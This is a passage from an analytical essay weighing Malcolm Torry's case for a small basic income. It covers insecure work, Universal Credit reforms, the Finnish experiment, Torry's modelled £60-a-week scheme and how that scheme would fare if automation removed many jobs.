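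Two-thirds of people on these contracts had been on them for more than a year, according to an earlier Work Foundation release, *Marked increase in the use of zero-hour contracts*. So a worker can keep the same job for years and still not know next week's income. Joe, a hospitality agency worker who kept a diary for the Work Foundation, averaged 45 hours a week, but during the diary week two of his shifts fell through and another ended early. Worry about hours may have spread. In 2017 about 1.7 million employees were very anxious about unexpected changes to their hours, and McCurdy's *Zero to hero?*, an August 2026 article for the Resolution Foundation, gives a figure of 2.4 million workers.

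The Citizen's Basic Income Trust supports its forecast of more fragmented work with a European Commission finding that 39 per cent of employed people in the European Union are self-employed or on non-traditional contracts. This figure doesn't measure how many people have insecure work. It includes self-employed dentists with thriving practices and may include parents who have chosen a secure three-day week, but it excludes permanent employees who rely on unpredictable overtime. It also covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show a rise.

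Torry's case doesn't require insecure work to be growing. If millions of people have erratic pay, the benefits system has to handle it whether or not their number has risen since 1995. He would be wise to treat growing precarity as he treats growing unemployment, as a possibility that the case for a basic income shouldn't depend on.

### Guaranteed hours

If irregular hours are the problem, a government could regulate them. The Employment Rights Act 2025 includes rights to a contract with guaranteed hours and to reasonable notice of shifts. These provisions are not yet in force, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Zero hours contracts* (2026), so the Act has not yet affected zero-hours work. Ministers had planned to start them in 2027, but their latest timetable gives no date.

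The new right will cover people with no guaranteed hours or "low" guaranteed hours. Ministers have still to define "low", but the government has said it prefers a threshold somewhere between eight and twenty hours a week. McCurdy calculates that a threshold of eight could leave out three-quarters of workers on variable-hours contracts. A higher threshold would cost employers more. Lutrario's *Zero-hours contract reforms could cost employers up to £2.9bn a year* (2026) reports government estimates of £350 million to £2.9 billion a year. In a survey by the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, 31 per cent of employers who use zero-hours contracts expected to make redundancies, according to Business Quarter's *Zero-hours reforms raise employer cost concerns* (2026). These firms would prefer a narrower law, and they made their predictions before anyone knew the final rules.

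The social policy researcher Anne Gray argues that regulation should come first. Writing for the Citizen's Income Trust, as Torry's organisation was then called, she warns that a small basic income would act as a wage subsidy. People could afford to accept a few badly paid hours a week, and employers would offer more such jobs. She cites France, Belgium and Germany in the 1990s, where rules that let people combine part-time wages with part-time benefits increased the number of very short and usually temporary jobs. A large enough basic income would have the opposite effect, because workers could refuse bad jobs, but Gray doubts that anyone can say how large it would need to be. Harrop and Tait also think a basic income could increase the number of people in precarious work while making their lives a little less precarious.

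This objection is serious for Torry, who proposes a small payment. Part of the answer is his point that a top-up such as Universal Credit makes up some of any pay cut, while a basic income does not. A basic income may therefore still be a subsidy, but a less harmful one. Under Torry's scheme, however, many workers would receive both a basic income and a top-up.

He would probably also deny that anyone has to choose between labour regulation and a basic income. The Trust's 2013 booklet, published while he was director, supported a minimum wage alongside a basic income, and Standing also campaigns for stronger labour regulation. Guaranteed hours would still leave many of the problems on the 2014 list unsolved. They can't help a self-employed driver in a quiet month, or a mother when officials must reassess her benefits because her partner has left.

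### A better means test

The other option is to repair Universal Credit. Policy in Practice suggests adding up a claimant's work allowances over twelve months and paying back whatever they lost because their earnings were irregular. In the example above, this would return the missing £220. Citizens Advice wants to let claimants move their assessment dates to fit their paydays, and choose payment twice a month, as people in Scotland already can. Griffiths and Wood suggest fixing awards for three or six months at a time.

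Some of these changes look cheap, and they could help people sooner than a basic income would. Moving an assessment date, for instance, would prevent some of the worst mismatches without changing anyone's entitlement. Torry would probably answer with the Trust's claim that no means-tested system will be able to cope with increasingly fluid employment. That claim is too strong if it covers every possible reform, since a means test could work tolerably well without being perfect.

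A means-tested award fixed for six months is predictable, but it doesn't rise when a claimant loses shifts in the second month. If officials correct it afterwards, they bring back the arrears and overpayments that made tax credits unpopular. If they adjust it every month, the claimant can't plan. Reformers can choose a better compromise, but they can't remove both faults while the payment depends on earnings. A basic income removes both only because it doesn't respond to earnings at all.

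## Would Torry's basic income be justified, and large enough, whatever technology does to jobs?

In June 2020 Torry advised the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee that Britain needed a benefits system suited to any future employment market. His evidence that a basic income would be worth having in any such market is much stronger than his evidence that it would always be large enough.

### The evidence to Parliament

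William Beveridge's post-war benefits system relied on full male employment, which no longer existed. Torry described "two layers of insecurity": many people's earnings were already unreliable, and nobody could tell whether earnings in general would stay secure. He thought governments should always be cautious, so the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most benefits, should assume that earnings will become less secure. A new system designed only for 2020 would become outdated, as Beveridge's had. Torry therefore wanted the simplest possible scheme, with a secure layer of income under people's wages and other benefits.

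Torry relies on a 2019 chapter by Gilbert, Huws and Yi, from a handbook he edited. They examine how new technology affects the number and quality of jobs, and conclude that a basic income would help workers to combine jobs, return to education and turn down degrading work. Torry quotes their claim that it would be "positive whatever shape the employment market takes in the future". But their conclusion depends on the tax and regulatory changes that come with the payment. A basic income funded by heavy taxes on low earnings could discourage work, whatever technology does to jobs.

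According to the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Torry talked about feasibility, pilots and computer modelling when he gave evidence on 11 November 2020, and did not mention technology. On his panel, Anthony Painter of the Royal Society of Arts raised automation and Nick Pearce of the University of Bath raised technological change. Torry agreed with them, but the point he took from the discussion was that the security of an income matters as much as its level, and possibly more.

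The call for caution is awkward for Torry because if a government should prepare for earnings to become less secure when it can't rule that out, it should for the same reason also prepare for many people to lose their earnings. The level of the payment would matter a great deal in that case.

### Reasons that need no forecast

*Evaluation of a Recovery Basic Income* (Torry, 2020) begins its case for a basic income with advantages that would apply in any year. A basic income would give people a secure layer of income, and those it took off means-tested benefits would keep more of what they earned. It would be simple to run and carry no stigma. It would also improve social cohesion, because everyone would receive it.

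The claim about incentives is the easiest to check. Torry's scheme would pay most working-age adults £60 a week. To fund it, he would raise the basic rate of income tax from 20 to 25 per cent and start taxing income at £4,000 a year instead of £12,500. National Insurance would also start at a lower wage. The table shows how much of an extra £1 of pay a worker earning £20,000 would lose, using 2020 tax rates and today's Universal Credit rule.

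| Worker's position | Loss before the scheme | Loss under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Never on Universal Credit | 32p | 37p |
| Taken off Universal Credit | 69p | 37p |
| Still on Universal Credit | 69p | 72p |

The second worker gains as much as Torry says, but the other two have slightly weaker incentives. The incentive weakens more for someone in a small part-time job. A Universal Credit claimant earning £6,000 a year now loses 55p of an extra £1, and would lose 72p under Torry's scheme unless the scheme took them off the benefit.

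Torry's own modelling suggests that the second group is small. The share of households on any means-tested benefit would fall from 29.3 to 26.4 per cent, so about one claiming household in ten would leave. That is hard to reconcile with his statement to the committee that there would be "far fewer people on universal credit". But more households would have claims small enough for a modest pay rise to end, and total spending on means-tested benefits would fall by 30 per cent.

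The same figures limit Torry's claims about simplicity and stigma. Judging by Child Benefit, the payment itself would be simple and free of stigma, but about a quarter of households would still have to go through a means test. His claim about cohesion is plausible, though he supports it only by observing that everyone would get the same amount.

### What the Finnish experiment shows about work

In 2017 and 2018 Finland's social security agency, Kela, paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people an unconditional €560 a month. They did not have to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. Torry reported a slight rise in employment in the second year, along with better wellbeing. He inferred that letting people keep more of their wages had encouraged work enough to outweigh any loss of effort from no longer requiring them to look for it.

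The committee's report, *DWP's preparations for changes in the world of work*, says the payment had no notable effect on participants' employment prospects, and Painter called the employment effects minimal in both years. These accounts are compatible with Torry's, because a slight rise can be too small to matter much. Finland also tightened the rules for unemployment benefit during the experiment, so a comparison between participants and other unemployed people may partly measure the effect of the new rules.

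The experiment also left out the taxes that would pay for a national scheme. Pearce told the committee that without them we can't know how people would respond. A Finn who found a job kept the full €560 and paid no extra tax, which is a better deal than most British claimants would get from Torry's scheme. Because every participant started out unemployed, the results can't show whether people with jobs would cut their hours.

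Torry accepts that the participants did not represent the whole population and that the experiment was not a true pilot of a basic income. In 2025 he told Jacobsen that the most important result was that employment did not fall. The experiment supports that claim for unemployed people, but it gives much less support to his 2020 prediction that any affordable basic income would be more likely to raise employment than reduce it.

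### What £60 a week would do

Torry modelled two schemes in April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic. The permanent one would pay £60 a week, or £3,120 a year, to adults aged 25 to 65. People aged 20 to 24 would get £40, and those aged 16 to 19 who had left full-time education would get £30. Pensioners would get £30 on top of their state pension, and Child Benefit would rise by £10 a week. The temporary scheme, a "Recovery Basic Income", would pay working-age adults £196.59 a week, half of what a couple needs under the Minimum Income Standard.

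| | System in 2020 | £60 scheme | £196.59 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in poverty | 17.5% | 13.6% | 8.1% |
| Children in poverty | 23.8% | 18.0% | 9.7% |
| Households on means-tested benefits | 29.3% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| Inequality (Gini coefficient) | 0.308 | 0.278 | 0.269 |
| Net cost per year | – | £26 million | £236.6 billion |

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. Higher taxes pay for the whole £60 scheme, so it reduces inequality nearly as much as the larger one. Average income in the poorest tenth of households would rise by £45 a week, and in the richest tenth it would fall by £112.

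For many workers the payment would mostly replace a tax allowance. Torry calculates that it would take £52.03 a week just to make up for the lower tax thresholds. The higher tax rate comes on top of that. For a single person who earns between £12,500 and £50,000 and claims no benefits, the rules of the scheme imply:

Extra tax per year = £2,080 + 5% of earnings

The extra tax equals the £3,120 payment for someone on about £20,800 a year. Someone on £30,000 would pay £3,580 more and end up £460 worse off. Of all households, 9.5 per cent would lose more than 5 per cent of their income, though only 1.3 per cent of those in the lowest fifth would. Torry thinks the losses among the highest earners are large enough for a government to introduce the scheme in stages.

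These results describe the reform's immediate effects, before anyone has changed their behaviour. To allow for the pandemic, Torry assumed that about 5 per cent of jobs had gone and reduced everybody's earnings by 5 per cent. This doesn't show what happens to workers who lose their whole wage, so the model is a poor guide to mass unemployment.

### If little changes, or work becomes more turbulent

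If AI changed employment no more than earlier office software did, the scheme would still reduce poverty by more than a fifth, and Torry could defend it without mentioning automation. He would have to show that it was a better use of higher taxes than, say, raising existing benefits. Martinelli (2019) likewise argues in *Basic Income, Automation, and Labour Market Change*, a review funded by Google DeepMind, that the main goals of a basic income are valid whatever happens with automation.

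Torry expects the number of jobs not to fall, but he expects people to lose and change them more often. His scheme suits this future best. The worker on £30,000 pays a net £460 a year while employed. If the job ends and finding another takes three months, the basic income provides £780 over that time without a claim, including £300 during the five-week wait for a first Universal Credit payment.

How much of this is extra money depends on the household. If a partner's earnings rule out Universal Credit, the whole £780 is a gain. If a person qualifies for Universal Credit, officials count the basic income against the claim, so the benefit is mostly certainty and better timing. The scheme is least generous to young adults, who may be the first to suffer if employers use AI instead of hiring beginners. A 23-year-old who couldn't find a first job would get £40 a week.

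### If most jobs disappear

In the third future, most people can't find any paid work. A payment of £3,120 would replace about a tenth of a lost full-time wage of £30,000. Torry would expect the payment to rise each year, but wages generally rise too, so the proportion would probably stay small. Even the temporary scheme, at £10,223 a year, would replace only about a third.

Many jobless people would get no more under the scheme than they could already claim in benefits, because officials would deduct the basic income from their Universal Credit. In 2021 a single adult over 25 got a standard £95 a week in Universal Credit, including a temporary £20 increase. Under the scheme, they would have had £60 in basic income and £35 in Universal Credit. Torry explains that the scheme would be unaffordable without this deduction. In mass unemployment, most jobless people's living standards would therefore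 still depend on means-tested benefits. The scheme would mainly help people who can't or don't claim those benefits.

The funding would also shrink, because it comes mostly from taxes on earnings. Under the scheme, the worker on £30,000 pays about £9,620 a year in income tax and National Insurance. When the job goes, the government loses that revenue and starts paying Universal Credit, less the basic income. Under the 2020 system it would lose about £6,040 and pay Universal Credit in full. After the deduction for the basic income, the lost job costs the government only about £460 a year more under Torry's scheme. The scheme is therefore hardly more vulnerable to job losses than the system it would modify, at least where the jobless can claim Universal Credit. But a country that lost half its wages would have to find another source of revenue for either system.

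Torry's view that the security of a basic income may matter more than its amount is reasonable for someone between jobs, but much less convincing for someone who doesn't expect to work again.

### Could the payment grow?

Torry's partial answer to this problem is that once a basic income exists, a government can raise it quickly in a crisis and lower it slowly afterwards. Britain could not have done this in 2020, because it had no single database of every resident's name, age and bank details. With such a database, ministers would only need to change the amount.

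This is an advantage in a pandemic or a sharp recession. But the larger payment would still cost £236 billion a year, more than the £199 billion the Department for Work and Pensions spent in total in 2019–20. Torry would cover the gap by borrowing or creating money, and thought the country could afford it for a year at most. If the jobs never came back, the crisis payment would end while people still needed it.

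If machines did most of the work, income would go largely to their owners, so the money for a permanent increase would have to come largely from them. Amodei has suggested taxing AI companies, and the anonymous BIEN article of June 2026 proposes a public fund with a stake in them. Torry told Jacobsen that much income now goes to large technology firms instead of to wages. He suggested that creating a limited amount of money could help to fund a basic income, but thought this could only be temporary because of inflation. In 2020 he also mentioned taxes on carbon and financial transactions.

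Martinelli gives two reasons for caution about such funding. Revenue from profits or public assets could be spent on other things, such as hospitals, so a basic income would still have to compete for it. It was also unclear in 2019 how far income had moved from workers to owners. Some economists found that, after adjusting for housing and self-employment, workers' share of income had held steady in major economies other than the United States. Mass automation would presumably make such a shift clear, but Britain would then have to collect its share of profits from companies based mostly abroad. Torry's method can't show how much Britain might raise this way because, as Pearce told the committee, the British models leave out corporation and wealth taxes.

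In 2025 Torry said his research had shown that a basic income will "never be enough for people to live on entirely". That is too strong, because his research looks for schemes that change the current tax system as little as possible and have almost no net cost. He also usually limits increases in income tax rates to three percentage points, though the 2020 scheme adds five. These conditions more or less guarantee a small payment.

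Martinelli modelled basic incomes across the European Union and reached a similar but more carefully worded conclusion. Martinelli called a payment that covered basic needs by itself "practically unfeasible under current circumstances". It would be unaffordable if existing benefits were kept, and abolishing them would push many poorer households further into poverty. A smaller payment alongside reduced benefits is affordable, but loses much of the simplicity and security that make a basic income attractive.

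Current circumstances would no longer apply if machines produced most goods. The economy might then be rich enough to pay everyone a comfortable income, if the government could tax the machines' owners. Torry doesn't claim to know what will happen to jobs, so he has little basis for saying what a basic income could never be.

### Why the committee was not convinced

In its June 2021 report, *DWP's preparations for changes in the world of work*, the committee said it was "not convinced" a basic income was right for Britain. It said the policy would be extremely expensive, would not direct help to those who need it most, and could take money from other services. The committee also thought automation was unlikely to cause mass unemployment. That counts against the automation argument but not against Torry, who had not predicted mass unemployment.

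Committee members agreed the paragraph containing this verdict without a vote, but they disagreed over whether the government should help local authorities and devolved governments study the idea. They rejected a recommendation to support feasibility studies by six votes to three, and a softer version that also covered pilots by five to four. The committee then adopted the whole report by six to four. Testing a basic income therefore had more support than the two words suggest.

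The cost objection applies poorly to Torry's scheme. The report quotes a minister's estimate that a basic income of £10,000 a year would cost about £400 billion, but Torry's payments would be less than a third as large, and his scheme includes taxes to fund them. The targeting objection is only partly right. Tchiyiwe Chihana of the UBI Lab Network, a campaign group, told The Big Issue that the committee was wrong on this point. Torry's figures partly support her, since the poorest households gain and the richest lose once the taxes are included.

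Peter Alcock, an emeritus professor of social policy, made a better objection in his oral evidence to the Work and Pensions Committee. He called a partial basic income "neither fish nor fowl", because people who need £60 a week can't live on it, others don't need it, and the country has to keep its existing benefits anyway. If ministers were willing to raise taxes, he would spend the money on health, education and social care first. The committee preferred to make sure that existing benefits cover claimants' basic needs. In mass unemployment, that would help a jobless claimant more than Torry's scheme, which would leave the claimant's total income unchanged. But the committee's approach would do less for people who don't claim benefits, and it wouldn't reduce means testing.

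In its November 2021 response to *DWP's preparations for changes in the world of work*, the government did not mention basic income. It defended Universal Credit as efficient and said that work "offers families the best way out of poverty", noting that only 3 per cent of children whose parents both worked full-time were in absolute poverty. That may be a good reason to help people into jobs while there are jobs, but it doesn't address what to do if there are none. Under a later government, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Basic Income and Social Security Benefits* (2025), a minister's written answer from July 2025, said that the department was not considering a universal basic income as an alternative system.

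### Full employment instead

Others would rather prevent mass unemployment than pay people an income during it. McGaughey argues in *Automation and the billionaires’ dystopia* that the number of jobs depends more on law and policy than on technology. His main example is the end of the Second World War, when 42 per cent of workers were no longer needed in the forces and munitions factories, yet full employment followed and lasted about 25 years. He wants governments to guarantee enough investment to give everyone a fairly paid job. Stronger unions and votes for workers on how companies are run could then turn higher productivity into a three-day weekend and longer holidays.

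McGaughey is right that governments can influence how many people have work. His proposal would also give people far more than £60 a week. But in 1945 there were houses to build and goods to make, and only people could do most of that work. What happened then shows that a country can quickly move millions of workers into new jobs when it needs their labour. If AI could do nearly everything more cheaply, the government would have to pay for jobs that employers no longer wanted to fill. It could still do this, perhaps in care or teaching, where people may prefer a human being. But it would need the same taxes on profits as a large basic income, and it would also have to support those who couldn't work.
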